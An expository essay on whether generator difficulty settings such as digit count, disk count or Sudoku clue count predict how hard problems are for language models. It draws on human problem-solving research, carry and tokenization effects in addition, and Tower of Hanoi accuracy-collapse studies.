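# Whether generator difficulty parameters track what is hard for AI systems

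## What a difficulty parameter is and what tracking difficulty would mean

Researchers often test AI systems on problems written by a computer program, called a generator, which produces puzzles, sums or proofs together with their correct answers. A difficulty parameter is a setting that the generator's designer intends to control how hard the problems are, such as the number of digits in a sum, disks in a puzzle or steps in a proof. A single problem from the generator is called an instance. Researchers usually plot the share of correct answers against the parameter. Reading a falling curve as a measurement of the limits of a system's abilities assumes that a higher setting makes the task harder for that system, and this assumption needs to be checked in each case.

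The systems are mostly language models, which are programs trained on large collections of text to predict what comes next. A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A long number usually takes up several tokens. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers, and the tokens in that reasoning are called thinking tokens. Testers normally limit how many tokens a model may write in one attempt, and this limit is called the token budget.

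### From a setting to a question with a known answer

For example, a generator might write addition questions with two n-digit numbers. The user picks n, say 3, and a seed, which is an arbitrary whole number that determines what a random-number routine will produce. The routine draws two numbers from 100 to 999, perhaps 482 and 359. The program puts them into a question ("What is 482 + 359?"), adds them and stores 841 as the answer. The same n and seed always produce the same question, and a different seed will almost always produce a different one. There are 810,000 possible ordered pairs at n = 3 and about 8 × 10³⁹ at n = 20.

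That supply is a large part of the appeal. Questions on a fixed list spread across the web and end up in the text that models learn from, after which a model may answer correctly from memory. Strong models also eventually answer nearly every question on a fixed list correctly, so the list no longer distinguishes between them. The owner of a generator can respond by increasing n, and nobody has to write an answer key for the new questions.

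*Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2026) presents a suite of generators built on this plan for planning, logic, grammar, causal reasoning and equations. Each has a single "difficulty knob", a decimal number that controls quantities such as the depth of a proof, the number of variables or the length of a plan. Outside programs (theorem provers, planners, algebra systems) check the answers. OpenAI's GPT-5 attempted 200 instances of each task at level 0 and 200 at level 5, and it failed more often at level 5 "for most tasks". So even in a carefully built suite, turning up the knob did not increase failures on some tasks.

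The three also describe their suite as immune to contamination by leaked questions. That is fair for individual questions, since a model can't recall the answer to a freshly generated one. But they also published ten million generated examples as training data, and a model trained on those will be very familiar with the type of question, even if it has never seen the particular one it is given. Models can therefore differ in how familiar they are with the task, even when every question is new.

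### Difficulty as a failure rate

From here on, "model difficulty" means the share of instances at a given setting that a given model fails, under a stated prompt, token budget and tool access. Changing any of these conditions can change that share. For example, a model that can run code can use a calculator to add two fifty-digit numbers, so the digit count hardly matters. If the token budget is too small for the full answer, the model will fail however good its reasoning is.

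The choice of model can matter most. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, gave models a paragraph and a list of words and asked how often each word occurred. With six words to count and paragraphs from the longer of two length ranges, o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, solved 95% of the instances. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, solved 30%. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a reasoning model from Google, solved none, although each model had five attempts at every instance. These models are old and their exact scores matter little now, but the results show that the same setting can be nearly trivial for one model and far too hard for another.

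Defining difficulty by failure rate leaves out why a model fails. Malek and colleagues would resist calling their longer paragraphs harder, since they describe their settings as adding computation "while preserving the fundamental difficulty". Similarly, counting words on a longer page is more tedious for a person but requires no new idea. Under the failure-rate definition, a tedious instance that a model gets wrong is still hard for that model. Anyone can measure a failure rate, but it cannot distinguish a model that lacks the method from one that has the method and makes a mistake, or from one that reached its output limit. Telling these apart takes other evidence, such as the errors themselves or a rerun with a higher output limit.

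Models can also fail more often on the version of a problem that any person would call easier. In the same work, Malek and colleagues collected 97 well-known brainteasers and made minimal edits to each so that the answer became obvious. One of the originals has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour, and the question is whether all can end up the same colour. They cannot, but proving it takes some thought. If there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, the purple and yellow ones can pair off and everyone turns maroon. Models tended to do well on the originals and badly on the trivial versions, often because they reused reasoning from the famous puzzle. Every model did better when the researchers kept the easy logic but changed the setting, for example by replacing the chameleons with fans of rival football clubs,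 so memory of the original was at least part of the problem.

### Ranking, spacing and continuation

The claim that a parameter tracks difficulty can mean any of three things, and people often shift from one meaning to another.

The weakest is about ranking, and holds when instances at a higher setting fail at least as often as instances at a lower one. Accuracy is then monotone in the parameter, meaning that it never rises as the parameter goes up. Even this can be hard to establish. On the shorter paragraphs in the counting task, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 95% with one word to count, 90% with three and 95% with six. With 20 instances per setting, each instance changes the score by five points, and the standard error on a score of 95% is also about five points. The three scores are therefore consistent with no change, a gentle decline or a slight improvement.

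A claim about spacing is stronger. It holds that equal steps in the parameter bring equal steps in difficulty, so that going from 10 to 20 costs a model as much as going from 100 to 110 would if the step were ten in both cases. There is a simple reason to expect otherwise. Suppose that a task takes n steps, that the model slips on each step with probability ε, independently of the rest, and that one slip ruins the answer. Accuracy is then

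(1 − ε)ⁿ.

When the error rate per step, ε, is 1%, accuracy is 90.4% at 10 steps and 81.8% at 20, a loss of almost nine points. From 100 steps to 110 it falls from 36.6% to 33.1%, and from 300 to 310 by about half a point. The number of steps therefore ranks problems perfectly by difficulty, but ten extra steps reduce accuracy by very different amounts. The logarithm of accuracy, n × log(1 − ε), falls by the same amount with every step, so whether steps count as equal depends on the scale one chooses. This also affects comparisons between models. A model that makes errors on 1% of steps drops below even odds at 69 steps, while one that makes errors on 0.5% stays above even odds through 138. Saying that the second model handles problems twice as long can therefore describe the same difference as saying that it makes half as many errors per step.

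Malek and colleagues offer this build-up of small errors as one explanation for falling scores, along with lost information in long texts and guessing from surface patterns. The last two would make the formula inaccurate, because a slip rate that grows with the length of the text makes accuracy fall faster than (1 − ε)ⁿ with any fixed ε.

Continuation is the claim that the trend at the tested settings carries on past them. In the counting task, o1 scored between 95% and 100% at every setting in the main comparison, which used minimum paragraph lengths of 50 and 150. Extrapolating from those scores would have given a roughly flat line, but when the researchers raised the minimum length to 2,000, o1 fell below 40% with three or more words to count. The earlier scores contained almost no information about where that drop would come.

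The design of a test therefore limits which of these claims it can support. For example, Lacombe and colleagues ran GPT-5 at only two levels, 0 and 5. Their results can show whether one of these levels is harder than the other, but not how hard level 3 or level 8 is.

All of this concerns averages, which can hide large differences between instances at the same level. At n = 3, the addition generator may produce 412 + 305, which involves no carrying, or 578 + 654, which involves a carry in every column. If a model fails half the time at some level, it may have an even chance on every instance, or it may always solve one half of the instances and always fail the other half. Both cases give the same average, and a tester can only tell them apart by trying the same instances repeatedly. If difficulty varies more within a level than between neighbouring levels, the parameter can rank the levels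 correctly and still be a poor guide to whether the model will solve the next question.

### How far size predicts difficulty for people

Much of the confidence that these settings track difficulty comes from human experience. Problems with more disks, more digits or longer proofs feel harder to people, so it seems safe to expect them to be harder for machines too. Psychologists have measured how well such intuitions hold for people, usually by timing how long they take to solve problems. Solving time differs from failure rate, but both can be used to study what makes one problem harder than another.

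The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The solver has to rebuild the stack on another peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks take seven. The number of disks is the natural difficulty parameter, and researchers have varied it to test language models, with disputed results.

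Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon (1985), in *Why Are Some Problems Hard?*, kept the puzzle the same size and varied how it was presented. They used isomorphs of the three-disk puzzle, which are problems whose positions and legal moves correspond one to one with the original's. In the "Monster Move" versions, three monsters pass globes of different sizes to one another, so the globes correspond to the disks and the monsters to the pegs. In "Monster Change", the monsters correspond to the disks, and the size of the globe each monster holds corresponds to the peg. A move changes a globe's size. If two globes are the same size, only the larger monster may change its globe, and no monster may change its globe to the size of one that a larger monster holds.

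Earlier experiments by Hayes and Simon had found that people took about twice as long to solve Change problems as Move problems. The 1985 work covered more versions and found ratios of up to 16 to 1 between the hardest and the easiest, which was the ordinary puzzle with disks and pegs, as Kotovsky and Kushmerick recount in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* (1991). The versions share one structure, so the number of choices at each point and the length of the shortest solution can't explain the gap, and a parameter that counts disks would be 3 for all of them.

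Kotovsky and Kushmerick favour an explanation based on working memory, the small amount of information that a person can keep in mind at once. To check whether a move is legal in the Move version, a solver sometimes has to compare globes in two different places, which is slower than comparing two globes held by one monster. In the Change version, the solver must first imagine a globe at its new size and then compare it. The extra time per move is too small to add up to a ratio of 16, but Kotovsky and Kushmerick argue that the extra demand on memory stops people from planning even two moves ahead. At first, people move slowly and get no closer to the goal. Once the rules have become routine, they finish in a minute or so, at much the same speed in every version. Most of the difference in difficulty therefore comes from the time spent in that first phase, and little of it from the length of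 the solution. A language model may or may not have a comparable bottleneck, since the rules stay in its prompt for the whole attempt.

Tools also affect how long people take to solve a puzzle and how many moves they need. In *Thinking With a Mouse*, Lewis and Spoor (1993) had students work on the three-disk Tower of Hanoi and on Monster Change, either with paper and pencil or on a screen where they could click on the objects and watch the result. The screen roughly halved the time for Monster Change. On the Tower of Hanoi it made people slower, and they averaged over 40 moves, compared with 10.5 for the paper group. Only six students used paper, so the exact sizes of these effects deserve little weight. Those six also took 42 minutes on Monster Change, compared with 14 for a similar group in the 1985 experiments, which Lewis and Spoor attributed to different kinds of participants. The Tower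 of Hanoi was easier than Monster Change in every condition, but how much easier depended on the participants and the tools they used.

There is far more data for Sudoku. The solver fills a 9 × 9 grid with digits so that none repeats in any row, column or 3 × 3 box, and the obvious setting for a generator is the number of digits it leaves as clues. Pelánek (2014), in *Difficulty Rating of Sudoku Puzzles*, compared possible predictors with people's average solving times on 1,089 puzzles from one website and 731 from another. The table gives the strength of each predictor's correlation with solving time, from 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (a perfect one).

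| What the predictor counts | fed-sudoku.eu | sudoku.org.uk |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracking steps in a computer search | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Clues at the start | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Cells the solver could fill next, averaged over the early steps | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Simple steps needed to rule out wrong digits | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Four measures of human-style solving, combined | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line prediction accounts for. The number of clues accounts for 6% or 7%, and the best combination of predictors for about 70% on one site and 90% on the other. Pelánek warns against comparing absolute values between the sites, because a collection with a wider range of puzzles produces higher correlations for any sensible measure. The predictors rank in nearly the same order on both sites, however. The effort of a computer search is a worse predictor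 than the clue count, so a puzzle that leads a program into many dead ends is not necessarily very hard for a person.

The difficulty of the individual deductions and the number available at each step predict how hard a puzzle is for people. One puzzle may offer ten cells to fill at the first step, for example, while another offers two. The effect of the number of available deductions is clear among puzzles that can be solved with only the two simplest techniques, some of which are still more than twice as hard as others. All the grids were 9 × 9, so the data have no bearing on whether a larger board is harder.

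Size predicts difficulty much better in mental arithmetic. Klein, Willmes and colleagues (2010), in *Categorical and continuous*, timed 16 men on 96 sums of small numbers, such as 27 + 48, with two possible answers on the screen. Three predictors accounted for 70% of the variation in average response time across the sums. The total of the tens digits contributed 54 percentage points, the total of the units digits 10, and the wrong answer shown 6. The men found it harder to reject a wrong answer that was off by ten than one that was off by two, so the format of the question also affected response time.

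It is less clear whether carrying itself makes a sum harder. People take longer on sums with a carry, which the review *Looking into the Calculating Mind* treats as well established. But in the regression by Klein and colleagues, whether a sum involved a carry was not a significant predictor of time once the total of the units digits was included. The two are so closely correlated (0.86 in this set of sums) that the data cannot show which of them slows people down. Time rose smoothly with the units total, which would make 17 + 39 (units total 16) harder than 24 + 37 (units total 11), even though both involve a carry and 17 + 39 has the smaller answer.

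Difficulty also depends on features other than size. *Arithmetic on Your Phone* reports that people solve one-digit problems with two equal numbers faster than their size would suggest, and likewise multiplications by five. In *Decade effects in mental addition*, Neth and Payne (2025) had 21 students add up lists of single digits in their heads and found that lists were easier if the running total landed exactly on a round number, as in 15 + 5. The lists with more round totals were also somewhat shorter and had lower sums, which would have made them easier anyway, so the timings of individual additions are better evidence. Those timings depended on the type of addition as well as its size. When the students could see two numbers at once and choose which to add first, they chose the order that made use of round totals.

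The 54 points that Klein and colleagues attribute to the tens digits measure the effect of how large the numbers are, but the n-digit generator controls only how many digits they have. It produces both 13 + 14 and 27 + 48 at n = 2, so the quantity that best predicted human response times varies freely within a single level.

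## Adding long numbers: digit count, carries and tokens

Longer sums are harder for language models on average. But two sums of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty, and for some models a sum tends to become easier when each number gains a digit. This happens because of how carries work, the order in which models write their answers, and how they split numbers into tokens.

### Carries come from the right, answers start from the left

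Long addition of 147 + 255 begins with the units column, where 7 + 5 = 12, so 2 goes down and 1 carries. The tens column gives 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, so 0 goes down and 1 carries. The hundreds column gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 402. The result in each column depends only on its own two digits and the carry from the column to its right, which is always 0 or 1 when adding two numbers.

A model that answers without written working has to produce the 4 first. Whether that digit should be 3 or 4 depends on whether the tens column carries. Usually the tens digits alone determine this. If they add up to 8 or less, there is no carry, and if they add up to 10 or more, there is one. If they add up to 9, the carry depends on the units. In longer numbers, a run of columns that each add up to 9 makes the carry depend on a column further to the right.

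Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, proposed that models take account of only one column to the right. They tested small open models on sets of 100 three-digit sums. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B got the hundreds digit right at least 99% of the time when the tens digits settled the carry, but 71% to 86% of the time when the tens digits added up to 9. Llama-3-8B, which writes three digits as a single token, had no trouble with these sums, but it showed the same weakness on six-digit sums, at the boundary between its two tokens.

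The columns that add up to 9 are clearly where these models fail, but some information from the units column probably does reach the first digit. Baeumel and colleagues treat the carry in these cases as a coin flip and predict 97.4% accuracy on the first digit, close to the 94.6% to 98.0% they measured. But their prediction assumes that all 19 possible totals of two digits are equally common. The most common total is 9, at one pair in ten, so a coin flip would give 95% accuracy, and three of their four measurements are higher than that. The models also score 71% to 86% when the column adds up to 9, well above the 50% expected from a coin flip.

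Adding more numbers makes the problem worse, because carries can be larger. With four numbers, a tens total of 28 may carry 2 or 3, depending on the units column, and the same kind of uncertainty affects 9 of the 37 possible totals. Gemma's accuracy on the whole answer fell from 96.5% with two numbers to 66.4% with three, 37.6% with four and 15.1% with five, although every number still had three digits. Lookahead cannot explain all of this drop, because the units digit needs no carry and Gemma still got it right only 75% of the time with three numbers and 58% with four.

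### From one digit to a hundred

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Google, is the most detailed test of digit count in large commercial models. The group drew 100 random pairs of numbers at every length from 1 to 100 digits, for 10,000 sums per model. The prompt was "What is A + B? Write just the answer." They graded leniently, ignoring commas and accepting a response if any number in it was the correct sum. The models were Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro (with and without the ability to run code) and Gemma 3 27B. Several of these can reason before they answer, but the paper gives no reasoning-effort settings, so the results don't show how much hidden working went into each answer.

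Accuracy fell well below 100% for every model that could not run code, and most already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. Accuracy sometimes rose as the numbers got longer. Some unevenness is expected with 100 sums per length, since the standard error is about five percentage points when accuracy is near 50%, but one irregularity was systematic.

Bie and colleagues then classified the wrong answers. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted left or right. For 555555 + 123456, shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006, so a response that starts with 567900 counts as misaligned. The test tries shifts of up to ten places in either direction and requires the first six digits to match. A random answer would pass about 0.002% of the time.

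The other common mistake involves what they call a close carry, a column whose total, including any carry from the right, is 9 or 10. A total of 9 is just too low to carry and 10 is just high enough, so an error of one in the total can change the next digit to the left. The test finds the first wrong digit from the left. It counts a close-carry error if that digit is one too high and the column to its right totals 9, or if the digit is one too low and that column totals 10. For 11 + 19 = 30, an answer in the twenties qualifies. If the first wrong digit were random, only about 2% of errors would qualify (a 19% chance that the neighbouring column is close, times one wrong digit in nine), so this test also rarely matches an error by accident.

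| Model | Errors that fit misalignment or a close carry | Digits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | up to 3 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | up to 3 |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | up to 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while misalignment was the most common error for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. More than a third of GPT-5's errors were neither type. A missed carry usually leaves only a few digits wrong, whereas misalignment makes nearly all of them wrong.

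### Counting close carries instead of digits

Suppose that a model writes every digit correctly except where the column to the right is a close carry, and that at each of those places it errs with probability p, independently of the others. The formula for accumulating errors from the previous section then applies, with close carries in place of steps, and the model solves a sum with n close carries with probability

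(1 − p)ⁿ.

The rule also predicts where the first error will fall. The chance of getting the first i close carries right and then missing the next is p(1 − p)ⁱ.

Bie and colleagues checked that second prediction. They took sums with exactly 15 close carries, usually about 75 digits long, kept the responses that were either correct or wrong by a close-carry error, and chose p for each model to match its overall error rate. This choice guaranteed the match in overall accuracy. The first errors fell roughly where the formula predicted, most closely for Gemma 3 27B, although several models were less likely to err at the last close carry. Because every sum had the same n, the test supports the independence of the errors more directly than it supports the predicted fall in accuracy as n grows.

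Each column has a 19% chance of being a close carry, whether or not a carry comes in from the right. Of the 100 equally likely pairs of digits, nine add up to 8, ten add up to 9 and nine add up to 10. A column is close if its digits add up to 9 or 10 without an incoming carry, or to 8 or 9 with one, and each case covers 19 pairs. (The leftmost column is slightly different because numbers don't start with zero.) The predicted accuracy, averaged over all sums with d digits, is therefore (1 − 0.19p)ᵈ. This falls as d rises, so digit count ranks problems correctly on average if close carries are the only source of error.

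For single sums it can be a poor guide. Here are two with ten-digit numbers:

- 4,259,178,368 + 3,378,476,297 = 7,637,654,665
- 4,526,715,243 + 3,214,223,856 = 7,740,939,099

The sum ending in 665 carries six times, but none of its columns totals 9 or 10. The sum ending in 099 carries twice and has six close carries. If p is 5%, the rule gives 100% accuracy on the sum with six carries and 0.95⁶, or about 74%, on the sum with two. A person doing long addition would probably find the sum with six carries harder.

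Six close carries in ten columns is unusual, but the number of close carries varies widely in long sums. A random 50-digit sum has 9.5 on average, and about 97% of such sums have between 4 and 15. With p at 5%, predicted accuracy is 81% for a sum with 4 close carries and 46% for a sum with 15, which are about the average accuracies at 21 and 80 digits. Difficulty can therefore vary as much within a single generator setting as between settings nearly 60 digits apart.

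Using a single value of p for every close carry is a simplification. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B, a small open model, adds three ten-digit numbers. For each column, they computed a "carry potential" by adding up everything to the right of the column and dividing by the column's place value. In 123 + 392 + 136, the parts to the right of the hundreds are 23, 92 and 36, which add up to 151, so the potential is 1.51 and the carry is 1. Errors were common when the potential was near a whole number and rare when it was about halfway between two. This pattern fitted a model in which Qwen3-4B estimates the potential with random noise, with a standard deviation of about 0.05, and then rounds down. The fitted standard deviation rose to 0.12 for sums of four numbers and 0.25 for sums of five.

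With two numbers, a close carry is exactly a potential from 0.9 up to 1.1, so the two accounts predict errors in the same places but with different probabilities. With noise of 0.05, a potential of 0.91 leads to an error about 4% of the time, and a potential of 0.99 about 42%. A close carry followed by another column that adds up to 9 should therefore be much riskier than one followed by small digits.

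### When long carry chains are easy

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, found that sums with a carry through every column were the easiest group tested, though they might seem the worst case if anticipating carries is the problem. The experiments used three versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, saved at successive stages of its later training. Each version received sums of two, four and six digits, including 16 problems at each length with a carry through every column and 16 "carry-distractor" problems, whose digits suggest carries locally but form no long chain. Depending on the version, accuracy was 96.8% to 100% on the long chains and 65.6% to 73.8% on the distractors, which were the hardest group.

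The percentages are rough because there are so few problems, and they exclude responses that hit the 2,048-token limit. Still, a gap of more than 20 points is too large to attribute to chance. The gap may be partly because a long chain need not contain any close carries. In 7777 + 8888, every column totals 15 or 16 and clearly carries. If the distractors contain many columns that total 9, they would be hard for the reason Baeumel and colleagues give.

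That explanation is incomplete, because some chains consist entirely of close carries. In 9999 + 1 every column totals exactly 10, and the carry potential at the top is exactly 1, where the noise account predicts a carry only half the time. But 9999 + 1 = 10000 is a very familiar sum. It was one of Dalton's test problems, and the only one of the 98 distinct four-digit equations that turned up in the public data from the model's later training. Half of the prompts also asked for step-by-step working, which removes the need to anticipate carries.

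Familiarity also mattered in another of Dalton's comparisons. When the models were prompted to write the answer with the units digit first, accuracy fell from 85.9% to 56.9% for the fully trained version and from 81.6% to 22.7% for the earliest. That order should make addition easier, since each carry is available when the model needs it. The two formats used different sums, but drops this large suggest that the models had seldom seen numbers written backwards. Digit count did rank these problems as expected. All three versions scored at least 97.7% with two digits and between 60.4% and 72.8% with six.

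### Why lengths divisible by three are easier for GPT-5

In the Google results, GPT-5 did systematically better when the number of digits was a multiple of three. The gap was clearest for long numbers and larger than sampling error would produce. Going from 62 digits to 63 therefore tends to make a sum easier for GPT-5, even though it adds a column.

The likely cause is GPT-5's tokenizer, the program that turns text into tokens. It splits digits into groups of three from the left and leaves any remainder at the end. A nine-digit number becomes three full groups, while the seven-digit number 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0. If all groups are full, every pair of groups carries when its total reaches 1,000. With one digit left over, the last pair carries at 10, and with two left over it carries at 100. A model that adds group by group would have to adjust its procedure to the length of the number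 and keep track of how the short group lines up.

Bie and colleagues tested this by looking for a repeating pattern in the rate of misalignment errors as the numbers got longer. They found a cycle of three digits in GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which all read digits in groups of three, but in none of the models that read digits one at a time. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o also tended to misalign numbers by three places, while the Gemini and Gemma models were usually off by one. This is good evidence that tokens affect misalignment, but single-digit tokens aren't necessarily better, since the models that use them made more misalignment errors overall.

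An earlier experiment, reported in *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024), showed that digit grouping can greatly affect accuracy. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 added numbers with seven to nine digits, with and without commas. A comma every three digits from the right forces the groups to follow the thousands and millions. Adding these commas raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. Other separators, such as # or $, worked about as well, so the familiar look of commas was not the reason. Extra spaces that lengthened the prompt without changing the groups did not help.

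Without commas, nearly all the errors came from sums whose answer had one more digit than either number. In 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, the answer splits into the tokens 118, 315 and 36, which no longer line up with 830, 208 and 0. GPT-3.5 solved only 8.25% of such sums. When it failed, it almost always got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. Singh and Strouse also plotted accuracy against the number of carries and found no trend, which fits the later finding that most carries are harmless and only the close ones cause errors.

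This mismatch does not explain GPT-5's cycle by itself. About 60% of random pairs of equally long numbers have a sum with an extra digit, and that share barely changes beyond the first few lengths. The short group at the end is a better candidate, because it disappears at every third length.

### Multiplication

Long multiplication also produces carries, but measures of carrying predict errors less well there. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small open models on 16,991 products, from one digit by one digit up to three by four, which they had to answer without intermediate steps. When the carry potential of Wen and colleagues was applied to Qwen3.5-2B's products of two-digit numbers, the noise model fitted worse than a flat line at the average error rate. In multiplication a carry can be much larger than 1 (the potential reaches 17 in 99 × 99), and the model has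 to combine several partial products, so an error can start in many places.

Products with no carries were still easier than products with one or two carrying columns, which were easier than products with more. But a product without carries, such as 40 × 22, also has small digits, so this comparison can't separate the effect of carrying from that of digit size.

Many of the errors had no obvious connection to carries. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit and the correct one were both odd or both even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. The pattern was weaker in the two other Qwen models and absent in the Llama and Gemma models, so it may be specific to the Qwen family. But most errors in the highest columns of the largest products were off by one, which would fit a failure to carry.

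One number is also not enough to describe the size of a multiplication problem. Gemma-4-E2B solved 11.6% of problems that multiply a two-digit number by a four-digit number but only 2.6% of those that multiply two three-digit numbers, although both have six digits in total.

### Newer models and code

By late 2026 the strongest models could add numbers far longer than the 100 digits of the Google study. *Sketchpad* (2026) reports results for sums of 10 to 1,000 digits, with 20 problems at each length. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, all set to high reasoning effort, solved every 10-digit sum. At 1,000 digits they solved 19, 17 and 9 out of 20, respectively. If errors occur independently in each column, 19 out of 20 means about one error per 20,000 columns, and 9 out of 20 means about one per 1,250. All three also solved every product of two 20-digit numbers, each of which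 takes 400 one-digit multiplications by the school method. The open model gpt-oss-120b solved all the 10-digit sums, none of the 1,000-digit sums and 3 of the 20 largest products.

Digit count therefore still separates models, but at different lengths than before. gpt-oss-120b and GPT-6.1 Sol would score the same on a test that stopped at 10 digits. With 20 problems per length, the gap between 19 and 17 at 1,000 digits could easily be chance.

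Written reasoning does not always bring this kind of improvement. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) compared three ways of prompting open models on sums of 5 to 35 digits. At 35 digits, Qwen3-32B with its thinking mode off got 26% right when it answered directly, 14% when it wrote out reasoning in its own way, and 39% when prompted to use a prescribed procedure that added one column at a time and recorded the carry. For the other models, the prescribed procedure was almost never the best of the three, so providing a correct method was not enough to make them reliable.

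In the Google study, Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution usually wrote a short Python script. It was the only system whose accuracy did not drop substantially as the numbers grew. Its errors occurred when it did not use the tool or when it miscopied the result.

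## Tower of Hanoi: output length and token budget

Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the output length, the number of steps or tokens that a correct answer must contain, while each extra digit in an addition problem makes the answer only about one digit longer. Researchers disagree about whether adding disks makes the puzzle harder in any way other than lengthening the answer.

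### Why each disk doubles the answer

The solver moves one disk at a time between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The standard solution is recursive, which means that it solves the puzzle by solving smaller copies of it. To move n disks from the left peg to the right one, the solver moves the top n − 1 disks to the middle peg, moves the largest disk to the right peg, and then moves the other n − 1 on top of it. If T(n) is the number of moves, then

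T(n) = 2 × T(n − 1) + 1, with T(1) = 1,

which gives T(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. No solution can be shorter, because the largest disk cannot move until all the others are on the one remaining peg, and afterwards they all have to be stacked again. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255, ten take 1,023 and twelve take 4,095.

Every move in the Tower of Hanoi follows the same rule. On odd-numbered turns, the solver moves the smallest disk one peg in the same direction around the pegs. On even-numbered turns, the solver makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk in place. The number of disks affects only the smallest disk's direction, which depends on whether that number is odd or even. A solver who can follow this rule for three disks needs no new idea for twelve, but has to keep track of more disks and make 4,095 moves without a mistake.

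### The Apple study

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles with adjustable size. These were the Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping (swapping two rows of pieces by slides and jumps), River Crossing (ferrying people under restrictions on who may be together) and Blocks World (restacking blocks in a given order). The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 (R1's counterpart without reasoning training) and OpenAI's o3-mini. The group took 25 samples per model at each size and let the Claude and DeepSeek models write up to 64,000 tokens. For the Tower of Hanoi, the models had to write out every move. A simulator checked the list, accepting solutions longer than the minimum but failing any list with an illegal move.

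Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was nearly perfect at five disks. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and accuracy was close to zero soon after. DeepSeek-R1, for example, solved 18.2% of its attempts at eight disks and collapsed at nine. (No score out of exactly 25 comes to 18.2%. The group discarded responses in the wrong format, which may have changed the total.)

Shojaee and colleagues gave several reasons to think that length alone did not explain the collapse in accuracy. Models used more thinking tokens as the puzzle grew, but fewer as accuracy approached zero, even though most responses were well below the token limit. This drop was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude. Accuracy also collapsed at about the same puzzle size when the prompt included pseudocode for the recursive solution. Claude made its first wrong move before move 50 with 12 disks, but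 after move 100 with 10. They concluded that current reasoning models may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

The pseudocode result is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seems, because the recursive solution is in many textbooks and a model that already knows it gains nothing from seeing it again. Shojaee and colleagues answer this objection with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle where supplying an algorithm did not help either. But that algorithm is a backtracking search, which tries possible moves and returns from dead ends. It does not specify the next move, so a model following it still has to search.

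The point of collapse also depends on the model. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), every model solved the two easiest levels of the Tower of Hanoi, and the weaker ones began to fail at the third. All models except Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 collapsed at the fourth.

### What independent slips would predict

The formula for accumulating errors applies here too, with moves as the steps. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, its accuracy at n disks is

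p^(2ⁿ − 1).

With p = 0.999, or one slip per thousand moves, accuracy is 97% at 5 disks, 60% at 9, 36% at 10, 13% at 11 and 2% at 12. Adding a disk roughly squares the accuracy, since the new solution contains the old one twice plus one move. A graph of accuracy against the number of disks will therefore show a sudden collapse even if the model is equally reliable on every move.

Improvements in reliability also look small on such a graph. Cutting the slip rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the length at which a model has even odds of finishing without a slip from 69 moves to 693, but this only takes it from six disks to nine. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly extend the length of task a model can complete. It also found that models fail at long tasks even when they are given a correct plan, much as they did with Apple's pseudocode.

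Independent slips explain why accuracy is high on small puzzles, why it falls steeply over a few added disks, and why knowing the algorithm does not help. They are also compatible with a test in which Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable next token. Its accuracy still collapsed, at eight disks instead of nine. This shows that random sampling did not cause the failures, but a model can also slip when the wrong token is the most probable one.

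The positions of the first errors are harder to explain with a constant slip rate. At a constant rate, the chance that the first error comes at a given move does not depend on the number of disks, so Claude should have got at least as far before going wrong with 12 disks as with 10. It did not. At eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 or 50. A constant slip rate of about 2% would put it there, but would also limit accuracy at five disks to 53%, and Claude was nearly perfect at five disks. The slip rate must therefore have risen with the number of disks, the length of the answer, or both. Independent slips also do not explain a fall in the number of thinking tokens.

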